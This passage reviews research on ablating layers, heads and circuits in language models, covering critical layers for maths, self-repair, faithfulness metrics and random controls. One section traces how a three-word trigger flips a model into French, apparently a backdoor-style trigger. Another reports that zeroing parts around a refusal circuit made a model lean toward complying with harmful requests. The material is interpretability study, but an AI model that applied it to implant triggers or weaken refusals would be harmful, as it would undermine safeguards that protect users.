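Perplexity on ordinary sentences is a weak indicator of whether a model can solve a problem. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) zeroed each layer of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B and had the models write out solutions to 1,000 GSM8K problems and 500 harder ones. Layer 23 was critical in Qwen, as were layers 15 and 18 in Llama. Removing critical layers lowered accuracy by 60% to 80%.

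They repeated the sweep on four versions of each model. One was the base model, which had only general training. The other three were trained further, one to follow instructions, one to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, and one by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The critical layers were largely the same in all four versions and at every level of difficulty. Nepal and colleagues suggest that efforts to improve reasoning might therefore work best by refining these existing structures. But their results only show that the models kept depending on the same layers. The improvements from further training could have come from changes in other layers.

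On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the largest drops were only 10% to 30%, and no layer stood out. These figures presumably exclude the earliest layers, since the models couldn't write coherent text without them.

A sample answer shows the kind of error that removing a critical layer can cause. Asked how many hours it takes to read 120 pages at 8 pages per 20 minutes, the intact Qwen correctly answered 5. Without layer 23, it laid out the right steps in fluent English but calculated 120/0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300 and eventually answered 30.

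*On the Limits of Layer Pruning*, which shares several authors with that study, tested arithmetic separately, using 200 problems of the form "(7 + 5) − 6" and scoring only the first token of each answer. Removing single layers near the middle of Llama 3.1 still caused large drops in accuracy, so the damage doesn't come only from small errors building up over a long written solution. The layers also matter for more than mathematics. In Qwen, removing layer 23 sharply increased the number of unbalanced parentheses in code. Summaries held up well, except when removing a layer made the text itself break down.

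A blog post from January 2026, *When Less is More*, gives an independent check on Llama 3.1 8B. Its author removed each of the 32 layers and measured both perplexity, which started at 15.31, and accuracy on 100 GSM8K problems. These are some of the results:

| Layer removed | Rise in perplexity | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48% |
| 0 | 10,183 | 0% |
| 1 | 19,103 | 0% |
| 7 | 1.59 | 17% |
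| 11 | 0.74 | 22% |
| 13 | 1.58 | 10% |
| 15 | 1.89 | 11% |
| 18 | 2.76 | 10% |
| 28 | 2.00 | 59% |
| 31 | 44.73 | 2% |

Layers 15 and 18 are again among the worst to lose. Layer 13 looks just as important, and 100 problems are too few to rank the three. Losing layer 11 affected perplexity less than losing any of the other 31 layers, but it cut accuracy in mathematics by more than half. Across all the layers, the effects on perplexity and on mathematics were almost uncorrelated (−0.08). Using perplexity to find the critical layers for mathematics would pick out those at the two ends of the model and miss those in the middle.

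### The same model on other tasks

Song and colleagues ran several other tests on Llama 3.1 8B. When the model had to find the value stored with a given key, removing one of the first few layers lowered accuracy by up to 80 points, while removing any other single layer left it nearly perfect. On HellaSwag, removing early layers lowered accuracy by up to 30 points, and removing later ones had almost no effect. On GSM8K, early and middle layers both mattered, and the worst losses were 60 points or more.

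They also used MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test, on which ablating any single layer lowered standard accuracy by no more than about 6 points. MathQA covers similar material to GSM8K, but the model only has to give the right option the highest score, without writing a solution. Some of the difference in results may be due to scoring, since accuracy on a multiple-choice test normally can't fall much below chance.

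Writing out an answer may not always make deep layers important. When Gromov and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 write out its reasoning on MMLU questions, it still tolerated a good deal of pruning. They concluded that deep layers matter more for reasoning than for producing long answers. Song and colleagues' tests of written MMLU answers, described earlier, suggested that writing out answers does make deep layers important. The two studies used different models, and only Gromov and colleagues repaired theirs with fine-tuning, so either difference could explain the disagreement.

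A different layer appears to be critical for answering science questions. *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (2026) removed layers from Llama 3 8B and tested the model on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Layer 16 | 82.8% |
| Layer 17 | 72.3% |
| Layer 18 | 81.7% |
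| Layer 19 | 82.7% |
| Layers 16 and 17 | 63.5% |
| Layers 17 and 18 | 55.0% |
| Layers 18 and 19 | 65.7% |

The paper calls the region around layers 17 and 18 a bottleneck because the model begins to clearly favor one answer there. Layer 17 stands out from its neighbors, although the model still answers most questions correctly without it. Removing layer 18 alone makes almost no difference, even though it is one of the critical layers for mathematics in the closely related Llama 3.1. Accuracy stays above 81% when either layer 18 or layer 19 is removed alone but falls to 65.7% when both are removed, so the single-layer results greatly understate the pair's importance.

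### When removing a layer helps

In the blog post, removing layer 28 raised Llama's GSM8K accuracy from 48% to 59%. The reported 95% confidence interval for the change is about −3 to +25 points, so the gain could be chance. Layer 28 was also the best of 32 attempts, and the best of that many noisy results will usually look good even if no removal helps. According to the post, several neighboring late layers gave smaller gains when removed, which makes a real effect somewhat more likely.

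*TELL-TALE* (Naim, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence. Its method tests the removal of each layer, keeps the removal that gives the highest accuracy on 500 to 1,500 examples, and repeats this on the shortened model until accuracy falls too far. Across five models and nine benchmarks, the best shortened model matched or beat the original. The largest gains were in mathematics. Llama 3.1 8B went from 39% to 59% on a harder selection of GSM8K problems after losing one layer. On ARC-Challenge, it gained only 1.6 points. The results varied little across five random seeds.

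The gains depended on choosing which layers to remove by measuring accuracy on the task itself. When Naim and colleagues chose them by cosine similarity instead, removing two layers lowered Llama's accuracy on an easier set of science questions from 79.5% to 58.5%.

Wietrzykowski reports something similar in SmolLM2, where he calls layers 14 and 17 "anti-layers". The ablation evidence is weak. Replacing layer 17 lowered perplexity by only 0.14 on his ten sentences, and replacing layer 14 raised it by 5%. Noise had a larger effect, lowering perplexity from 22.6 to 18.5 when added to layer 17 and to 19.4 when added to layer 14, but he would need to repeat the test on much more text.

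If removing a layer really does improve the score, that layer is a candidate for the bottleneck and worth considering for training, even though a ranking by ablation damage would put it last. However, the improvement doesn't show that training could make the layer's contribution useful.

### A critical position instead of a critical layer

The language-switching trigger that Kulumba and colleagues studied works through a single path that spans several layers. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather information about the trigger's three Latin words at the last token position. No head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten account for only 20% to 25%. The signal then passes through the middle layers, where no MLP sublayer adds to it. The MLP in the last layer turns the signal into a preference for French words, and this step accounts for about 62% of the effect. A search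 for critical components would therefore lead to the last MLP.

When positions were tested, however, corrupting the last position at any layer stopped the switch to French. When Kulumba and colleagues patched in values from a run corrupted by noise, the effect was more than 100%, meaning the output moved further from French than in the corrupted run itself. When they corrupted the run with common English words instead, the effect was around 95%. From layer 28 onward, corrupting the other eight trigger positions had almost no effect.

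This result is unavoidable at the very end of the model, because the model predicts the next token from the last position alone. The results from the middle layers are more informative, because they suggest that the signal does not stay at the earlier positions until a later attention head collects it.

So the bottleneck appears at every layer, but no middle layer is critical for the switch. Skipping a middle layer would probably leave the signal intact, since the residual stream could still carry it. Fine-tuning a middle layer because the signal passes through it would train a part that contributes little to the behavior.

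### Which patterns recur across models

The most widespread pattern is that models depend on their early layers. This pattern appears in models from 124 million to 70 billion parameters and under several kinds of ablation. It also appears in Falcon-H1, a hybrid that combines attention with state-space components, which carry forward a running summary of the text. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026), removing all the state-space components in the first third of the model lowered MMLU accuracy from 56.8% to 25.5%, while removing those in the last third lowered it only to 53.8%.

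The importance of the last layer varies more between models. It is critical in Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, and swapping it with the layer below was disastrous in Pythia, but GPT-2's predictions stayed largely the same after that swap. In the blog post's tests, Mistral 7B scored 37% on GSM8K with its last layer and 40% without it, while Llama 3.1 scored almost zero without its last layer.

Other models also have middle layers that are critical for mathematics, but at different depths. Song and colleagues found that removing layer 6, 23 or 35 of Qwen3-8B caused a large drop on GSM8K, and the worst losses exceeded 50 points. Layer 23 is also the critical layer in Qwen 2.5 7B, but the match means little because that model has 28 layers and Qwen3-8B has 36. In Falcon-H1, removing all the attention components in the middle third of the model reduced GSM8K accuracy from 40% to zero. The critical layers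 seem more stable within one model. Two separate groups found layers 15 and 18 to be critical in Llama 3.1, and further training hardly changed their locations.

No other sweep described here found a middle layer that affected perplexity as much as layer 11 did in SmolLM2. In Llama 3.1, removing any one of layers 2 to 29 raised perplexity by less than 3.5 points. The difference may be because SmolLM2 is so small, or because Wietrzykowski replaced layers instead of skipping them. Testing these explanations would require applying both methods to both models.

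Which layers appear critical can depend on the measure. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) tested how well models distinguish different meanings of a word after losing a layer. In GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, removing a layer in the first half did severe damage, but the damage fell steeply from layer 6 onward. The 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B showed a similar fall at layer 30. However, in the same experiment, a measure that compares the full set of predicted probabilities still showed 95% degradation in the late layers, so nearly every layer would count as critical by that measure.

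## How do the remaining layers react when one is removed?

An ablation sweep measures damage at the model's output, after the later layers have run on an altered residual stream. If those layers make up for some of the loss, the measured damage understates what the missing layer normally does. If they make errors because their input has changed, the measured damage includes those errors too.

### The Hydra effect

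*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured each sublayer's importance in two ways. The experiments used a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball".

The first measure, the direct effect, is how much a sublayer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. It requires no ablation because the final residual stream is a sum, so multiplying one term by the final matrix gives that term's share of the logit. The second measure, the total effect, is how much that logit falls when the sublayer is ablated, including the reactions of all the later layers.

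McGrath and colleagues found that the direct effect of ablating a sublayer was larger than the total effect for most layers and prompts. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, because ablation removes the sublayer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers that use it.

McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention sublayer of layer 18. The attention sublayer of layer 20 then added much more to the answer's logit than it does in the intact model, while the other attention sublayers hardly changed. Late MLP sublayers, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, lowered it by less. The researchers called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

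For ablations in the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention sublayers contributed more of the response when the ablated layer was early, but by layer 23 nearly all of it came from the MLPs.

Later layers can compensate more for the loss of some layers than others, which can change how the layers rank. Suppose a middle layer adds 3.0 to the answer's logit, and later layers restore 70% of that when it is removed. The measured damage is 0.9. The last layer adds only 1.0, but no layer follows it to compensate, so its measured damage is 1.0. An ablation sweep would rank the last layer above the middle one, although the middle layer normally contributes three times as much.

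It isn't clear why models can compensate for a missing layer, since nobody removes their layers in normal use. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a model at each training step, could train the rest to compensate, but this model was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training sometimes breaks a component, which would favor models that can work without it.

### Backup heads and rescaling

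The best-documented backups are in GPT-2 small. On the John and Mary task, three attention heads called name movers do much of the copying of the right name to the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three, and the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight other heads, which earlier researchers had identified as backups, raised their combined direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. When they held those eight heads at their normal outputs during the ablation, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the change in the backups does support the answer.

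Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect on ordinary text in several model families. They define self-repair for a single head as

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head normally adds 0.5 to the logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In experiments, self-repair occurred for many heads in later layers, but the amount varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

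Some of this repair doesn't come from other heads or MLPs at all. Just before the final matrix, the model divides the residual stream by a number S, which is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head's contribution usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything that remains gets larger. For a head with no later attention or MLP sublayer to react to it, the change in the logit is

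(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. Without the 2% change in scale, the logit would have fallen by 0.5, so the rescaling offsets more than half of the drop.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they regard the figure as only a rough guide. Zero ablation can distort the scale the most. Zero-ablating one head in the last layer of a small model sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been helping. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation or keeping the scale fixed while ablating. When Gong and colleagues kept it fixed, the backup heads retained about 80% of their increase in importance, so rescaling accounts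 for little of that increase.

Self-repair can also occur because later components stop opposing the one that was removed. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit, and later neurons respond by subtracting 0.7. Without the head, the neurons no longer subtract, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The formula counts this as 0.7 of self-repair, but no other component has taken over the head's function. Rushing and Nanda found neurons like this in the last MLP sublayer of several models. They also found that different neurons were responsible on different prompts, and concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

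### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components that seem to compensate for an ablated component were already opposing it in the intact model, and that ablation merely reduces that opposition.

Researchers asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each true statement was paired with one that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons (the core) accounted for a little over half of the model's preference for the right answer. The researchers set the core to different values and observed how later components responded.

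The dose places each of those values on a common scale. If a core neuron's activation is a on the current prompt and a′ on its partner, the midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2 and the contrast is Δ = a′ − a. Setting the neuron to a value v gives the dose

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

For example, if a neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one, then m is 4 and Δ for the true statement is −2.

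| Value given to the neuron | Dose | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +1 | Normal activation |
| 4 | 0 | No information about which statement it is |
| 3 | −1 | The false statement's activation |
| 0 | −4 | Far beyond the false statement's activation |

Zero ablation here strongly reverses the neuron's signal rather than just removing it, and the model would never receive this reversed signal from either statement. On the false statement, the contrast has the opposite sign, so setting the neuron to zero is a dose of +4, which exaggerates the normal signal.

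Mean ablation can overshoot too. If the average over many statements is 4, the dose for this pair is 0, as intended. But for a pair with activations of 4.6 and 4.4, the midpoint is 4.5 and the contrast is only −0.2, so the same average gives a dose of −5. Ahmad and colleagues found mean-ablation doses as large as 5.1. Resample ablation from a balanced set of true and false statements is about equally likely to give a dose near +1, which changes almost nothing, or near −1, which reverses the signal.

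To measure a later component's contribution E at each dose, they swapped its activation for the one it has on the partner statement and recorded how far the model's preference for the right answer fell. Between doses of −1 and +1, the contributions followed nearly straight lines:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The constant "own" is what the component contributes at dose 0, and γ is how strongly it responds to the core. If γ is positive, the component passes on the core's signal, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a relay. If γ is negative, the component is a counterweight, and its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens.

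A neuron in layer 31 of Mistral 7B has an "own" value of about −0.39 and a γ of about −0.40. Its contribution is −0.79 normally, −0.39 at dose 0 and roughly zero at dose −1. Removing the core's signal (dose 0) therefore raises the neuron's contribution by 0.40, but the contribution still counts against the right answer, only less strongly. An experimenter who saw the rise might wrongly conclude that the neuron was compensating for the lost signal.

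A component that switched on only when the core failed would stay flat at first and then rise. To check for this, Ahmad and colleagues fitted straight lines to three doses and tested them at two intermediate ones. The typical error was 9% of the component's range. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had a slope reliably different from zero. They chose components linked to words about truth and falsehood, so the proportions may not hold for the whole model.

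They also tested ten heads in GPT-2 small that come after the main name movers. Seven followed the law, all as counterweights, including five that they list as backup heads. The strongest by far was a head already known to suppress names that the model is about to predict.

### Which earlier claims still hold

If this account is right, it is misleading to say that a backup "takes over" after an ablation. The account could also explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found, since random replacements deliver different doses on different prompts.

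The counterweight account can also fit Gong and colleagues' results, because a counterweight can still favor the right answer overall. A head with an "own" value of 0.3 and a γ of −0.2 normally contributes 0.1, and contributes 0.3 once the core's signal is gone. The eight backup heads also contributed positively before the ablation, and more after it. Their response grew gradually as Gong and colleagues removed more of the name movers, as expected from a standing response to the signal.

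The original measurements still hold. Ablation damage understates a component's direct contribution whether later components replace that contribution or only stop counteracting it. McGrath and colleagues' finding about the late MLPs fits the second description. Rescaling also remains a problem. Ahmad and colleagues found that it explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, but those were responses to swapped activations, which need not reduce the residual stream's norm. They say experiments that delete a component must still control for rescaling.

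They also don't rule out that some components are inactive in the intact model and switch on only after an ablation. Their evidence comes from single neurons, attention heads and similarly small components on two narrow tasks. Nobody has shown that layer 20's response in the Chinchilla model follows the same law.

Related evidence about whole layers comes from *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of the seven model families studied, including Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the model tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added, with an average cosine of about −0.2 between the two contributions. Doubling a layer's output made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing the output often made the next layer's contribution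 point partly in the direction of the missing one, especially early in the model. The change between these extremes was nearly linear, as in the dose law.

This means part of what a layer adds is temporary even in normal use. A layer that mostly corrects its predecessor could also look more important than it is, because removing it leaves the predecessor's errors in the stream. But correction between neighbors can't explain all self-repair, because Patrawala and colleagues didn't find such correction in GPT-2, where the backup heads are.

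### Layers that share a job

Self-repair makes one-at-a-time tests unreliable in much the same way as in the earlier example, where either of two layers was enough. In GPT-2 small, ablating the name movers and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Gong and colleagues prove that measuring each component only in the intact model can fail to distinguish a completely inactive backup from an irrelevant component.

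To find backup heads, Gong and colleagues ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once with the main components already removed, and look for candidates whose effect is larger the second time. This method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for single ablation. But the experimenter has to know the main components first. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, which is no better than chance.

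A job can also be spread over neighboring layers. In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (2026) studied Laya, a 28-layer model that answers questions by scoring a list of options, each with a name and a description. When they attached the names to the wrong descriptions, a fine-tuned version of Laya often chose the option with the right name but the wrong description. They then blocked attention from the position where the model scores each option to that option's name.

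| Layers where attention to names was blocked | Share of answers that followed the name |
|---|---|
| None | 66.9% |
| Layer 16 | 25.7% |
| Layers 14 to 17 | 16.2% |
| Layers 16 to 19 | 15.0% |

Layer 16 had the largest effect of any single layer, 41.2 points, but this was smaller than the effect of the four-layer windows. Blocking layers 14 to 17 left accuracy almost unchanged, at 90%, when the names were on the right descriptions. Ablating a single head had an even smaller effect, at most 8.8 points.

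Khan and colleagues describe name reading as redundant across layers 14 to 17. But blocking layer 16 alone produced about four-fifths of the effect of blocking all four, and the other three layers might simply account for the rest. Showing that layers can replace one another requires finding that removing them together does more damage than the sum of removing each one separately, as was the case for the name movers.

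An ordinary layer sweep would have missed layer 16. Khan and colleagues also replaced the outputs of all the heads in one layer at a time with averages. The share of answers that followed the name fell most in layer 12, by about 12 points. It fell by at least five points in six layers, but layer 16 was not one of them. This is probably because layer 16 contains both heads that push answers toward the name and heads that push them away from it, with some of the largest effects in each direction. Ablating all the heads removes both effects, so the net change may be small.

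### When an early layer looks specialized

In the same sweep of whole attention sublayers, ablating layer 0 or layer 2 reduced the model's tendency to follow names by at least five points. Blocking attention to the names showed that the model doesn't need to read them in layers 0 to 11 to make this mistake. In layer 0, about 88% of the attention from the positions that score the options goes to those same positions. Layers 0 and 2 probably help prepare information that later layers use when they read the names.

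Early layers are especially easy to mistake for specialists because so much of the model comes after them. McGrath and colleagues found that Chinchilla's early layers had almost no direct effect on the answer, but ablating them had large total effects, nearly all of which came through later layers. If the first layer turns tokens into a form that every later layer needs, as Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark suggest, then removing it will ruin performance on factual recall, mathematics and almost any other test. Someone who ran only one of these tests could wrongly conclude that the layer was specific to that task.

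In the blog post's sweep of Llama 3.1, removing either layer 0 or layer 13 badly hurt the model's math performance, but only removing layer 0 also ruined its handling of ordinary text. Layer 13 is therefore the better candidate for a layer that matters specifically for math.

A small direct effect doesn't prove that an early layer is general-purpose, because an early component that serves only one task also has to work through later layers. In Heimersheim and Nanda's "Nobel Peace" example, the first-layer head that copies "Nobel" forward might add nothing directly to the logit of "Prize", yet the answer depends on it.

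## What checks should a claimed bottleneck pass?

A layer-by-layer sweep always puts some layer at the top, even in a model that has no bottleneck. Six checks help to show whether the top layer, head or circuit is special:

1. Ablate it with several kinds of replacement. If only one kind does much damage, the replacement itself may be the cause, or the model may need the component's constant output and not its information about the input.
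2. Test whether it is sufficient for the behavior as well as necessary. If it is only necessary, other components supply something the behavior also needs.
3. Ablate random components of the same number and kind. If they do as much damage, the result reflects how much the experimenter removed, not which parts.
4. Test unrelated tasks. If they suffer as much, the component does something general.
5. Repeat the search with new examples, other random seeds and reworded prompts. If a different component comes out on top, the first result owed something to chance or wording.
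6. Ablate it together with other components. If a pair does far more damage than the sum of its parts, single ablations have missed components that can substitute for each other.

### How the score depends on the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind any faithfulness score. Researchers choose how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate whole components or only the connections between them, what to replace them with, and at which token positions. They also choose whether to start from a clean or a corrupted prompt, and whether to alter the circuit or everything outside it. Seven earlier studies each used a different combination.

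These choices greatly affect the score of the published GPT-2 small circuit for the John and Mary task. In the original study, replacing everything outside the circuit with average outputs preserved 87% of the model's logit difference. The score rose substantially when Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead of whole components, and fell when they ablated every token position. Some combinations of choices scored above 100%, and others scored below zero, meaning that the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit.

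The score also depends on whether you average before or after dividing. Suppose the intact model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit alone has 3 and 1.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 90%, but averaging the two percentages, 75% and 150%, gives 112.5%. Measured scores also varied widely between prompts, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual examples. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

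Two kinds of ablation can give different results that are both correct. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that computes the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the position of each character. This connection seems unnecessary when its activation is swapped for one from another input, because positions are the same in every input, but essential when the activation is zeroed, because that destroys the position information. The circuits with and without the connection are both correct, and the experimenter has to decide whether working out positions is part of the task.

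### Necessary, sufficient, and not unique

Ablating a circuit tests whether it is necessary, and ablating everything else tests whether it is sufficient. A single layer can't run on its own, so denoising is the nearest equivalent to a sufficiency test for a layer.

Seth and colleagues measure sufficiency in two ways in their toolkit, CircuitKIT. The patching test replaces all activations outside the circuit with those from a corrupted prompt, while the ablation test sets them to zero. On both tests, a score of 1 means the circuit matches the intact model, and 0 means it does no better than the corrupted run. They compared six ways of finding a circuit for the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small, where earlier researchers had identified 15 important heads.

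| Method | Patching | Ablation | Known heads among its top 15 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 |

The first three methods use gradients. CD-T instead splits each activation into relevant and irrelevant parts and follows the relevant part through the model. Its circuit did well on both tests, but its top 15 components included 12 MLP sublayers and none of the known heads.

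The overlap counts only the top 15 components, but the tested circuits kept about 70% of the model, or roughly 109 of its 156 heads and MLP sublayers. Many of the known heads could therefore have been in CD-T's circuit but ranked below the top 15.

Much smaller circuits for the same task can also differ almost completely. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for a circuit for one task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each under 4% of the total, and shared only 96. With everything else set to zero, each circuit chose the right name every time. Removing either one from the full model lowered accuracy to about 46%, roughly chance, even though more than 90% of the other circuit remained.

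So more than one circuit can pass both tests. Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms support the task side by side in normal operation. That may be too strong, since their search could pick any connections that produce the right answer in isolation, and the intact model may not rely on them in the same way. But their result does show that passing both tests isn't enough to establish a circuit as *the* mechanism.

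### Why patching and ablation scores disagree

Seth and colleagues then used EAP-IG to find circuits in six model families, on the John and Mary task and on a task about comparing years. All 12 patching scores were at least 0.91, but the ablation scores ranged from 0.24 for Gemma 2 to 1.00 for Phi-2, both on the John and Mary task.

Patching and zero ablation remove different information. A corrupted prompt usually has the same grammar and length as the clean one, so under patching, the components outside the circuit still supply the information the two prompts share. The circuit only has to supply the difference, such as which name appeared twice. Zero ablation removes the shared information from those components too, and it gives the later layers inputs that never occurred in training.

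Patching and zeroing can give very different results for the same circuit. In a small Qwen model, a circuit for refusing harmful requests recovered 85% of the refusal signal under patching. When Seth and colleagues zeroed everything outside the circuit, the score was −2.61, and the model leaned toward complying with harmful requests. The circuit evidently needs the rest of the model to work properly, so the patching result alone doesn't show that the refusal mechanism has been isolated.

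The same difference helps explain why a faithful circuit can be a poor guide to changing a model. Seth and colleagues pruned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by removing the 30% of components that each method ranked lowest, then tested it on yes-or-no questions. EAP-IG had a high patching score, but the model pruned with it kept only 57% of its original accuracy. The model kept 99% with IBCircuit and 103% with a standard pruning method that doesn't look for circuits. Across ten methods, the correlation between the patching score and the accuracy kept was −0.78.

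The intact model answered 75.5% of the questions correctly, so "keeping 57%" means answering about 43% correctly, which is worse than flipping a coin. Patching left the unwanted components running on a similar prompt, while pruning permanently deleted them and their constant contributions. This difference can explain why a good patching score doesn't guarantee good pruning, but not why the correlation was so strongly negative. That correlation comes from one model, one task and one random seed, and its sign changed between tasks in the researchers' wider tests.

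Storing some components at lower precision gave a different pattern. Ablation scores predicted how much accuracy the model kept (correlation 0.73), while patching scores hardly did (0.23). Experimenters should therefore test a circuit in the way they plan to use it. In CircuitKIT's fine-tuning experiment, using the circuit to choose weights did no better than choosing them at random.

### Removing a direction without removing the information

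Some experimenters ablate a single direction in a layer's activations instead of a whole component. To find the direction, they train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a variable, such as the number of open brackets, from the activations. Then they delete the direction the probe uses and check whether the model gets worse at the task.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that a probe's loss of accuracy on altered activations doesn't test necessity, because the information is still there. A new probe trained on the altered activations regained the original accuracy in every case tested. The models included small transformers and other kinds of sequence model.

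Deleting the direction a probe uses may not show whether the model needs the answer y at that layer, because the layer may store y more than once. Suppose a layer has two coordinates and stores y in both, as (y, y), and the probe uses the first copy. Deleting that direction leaves (0, y). If the later layers read the first copy, the model fails even though y is still available. If they read the second copy, the output does not change, even if the model depends entirely on y.

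Jiang also deleted random directions along which the activations varied about as much as along the probe's. Deleting these removed at most 0.4% of the accuracy above chance, while deleting the probe's direction removed close to a third of the accuracy on the bracket task. The damage was therefore specific to the probe's direction, but that doesn't prove necessity either, since a new probe could still read the variable.

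To remove the information itself, Jiang deleted a direction, trained a new probe, deleted that probe's direction, and continued until new probes did no better than chance or 100 directions were gone. The control was a random set of directions of the same size. These are the results for a four-layer transformer with 128 numbers in its residual stream:

| Task | Directions deleted | Accuracy above chance lost, probe directions | Accuracy above chance lost, random directions |
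|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even number of 1s | about 96 | 94.5% | 0.1% |
| Bracket depth | 32 | 82.9% | 3.8% |
| Bracket depth | 100 | 93.2% | 58.6% |

On the odd-or-even task, deleting a single direction had reduced performance by less than 5%, so the layer had looked unimportant. In the last row, deleting 100 of 128 directions wrecks the model regardless of which ones are chosen, so the comparison at 32 directions is more informative.

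The test can also come out negative. In one run of Mamba, a model that doesn't use attention, deleting 23 directions reduced the accuracy of newly trained linear probes to chance, but the model still solved the odd-or-even task. The model evidently didn't depend on the variable in that form at that layer, though a linear probe can miss information stored nonlinearly.

The same caution applies to skipping a layer, which removes only what that layer adds. If skipping it does little damage, a probe on the later layers could show whether the information reached them by another route. But probes don't reliably identify critical layers. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, bracket depth was easiest to read at layer 11, but deleting the probe's direction did the most damage at layer 7.

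### Choosing a fair random control

A random control has to match the chosen set in everything that could affect the damage from ablation, except the claimed function. This includes the number of components and their depth, because removing early components tends to do more harm.

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, used both kinds of matching. Wang used the weights of GPT-2 small to identify a group of 30 heads that seemed closely connected, including the model's five main induction heads. These help the model continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the first time. To test this, Wang fed the model a string of random tokens twice and measured how much better it predicted the second copy than the first. Replacing the 30 heads' signals with their averages removed 94.7% of that improvement. Random sets with the same number of heads in each layer typically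 removed 1.9%.

Matching a random control by layer fails when the chosen heads make up most of a layer. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, the chosen group had 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, including more than half the heads in each of 17 layers. Those layers had too few other heads, so 222 of the 443 heads in the control came from the group itself.

| Model | Chosen group | Control matched by layer | Control matched by size only |
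|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |

The figures are the share of the copying improvement that ablation destroyed. GPT-2's layer control differs slightly from the one above because Wang drew new random sets. For Pythia, the size-matched control is more useful because it excludes the group's own heads, but it can't rule out an effect of depth. In GPT-Neo, even ablating random heads outside the group destroys most of the copying ability, so the experiment can't show that the chosen group is special.

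Wang drew five random sets for each control. A common formula for the p-value is (k + 1)/(N + 1), where N is the number of random sets and k is how many do at least as much damage as the chosen one. With five sets, the p-value can't go below 1/6, or about 0.17. With the 500 random directions Jiang used, it can go as low as 0.002. The gap between 94.7% and 1.9% is convincing anyway, but a smaller gap would need many more random sets.

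A random control also shows when a sufficiency test is too easy. Seth and colleagues' circuit for the John and Mary task in Gemma 2 had a perfect patching score but did only 1.2 times as well as a random selection of the same size. *MechRL* (2026) includes this comparison in its standard tests because a program that searches for high faithfulness can find a circuit that merely exploits the scoring rule.

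If the claimed bottleneck is a single layer, the natural controls are the other layers, which the ablation sweep has already tested. The most useful comparisons are with layers at a similar depth.

### Does everything else still work?

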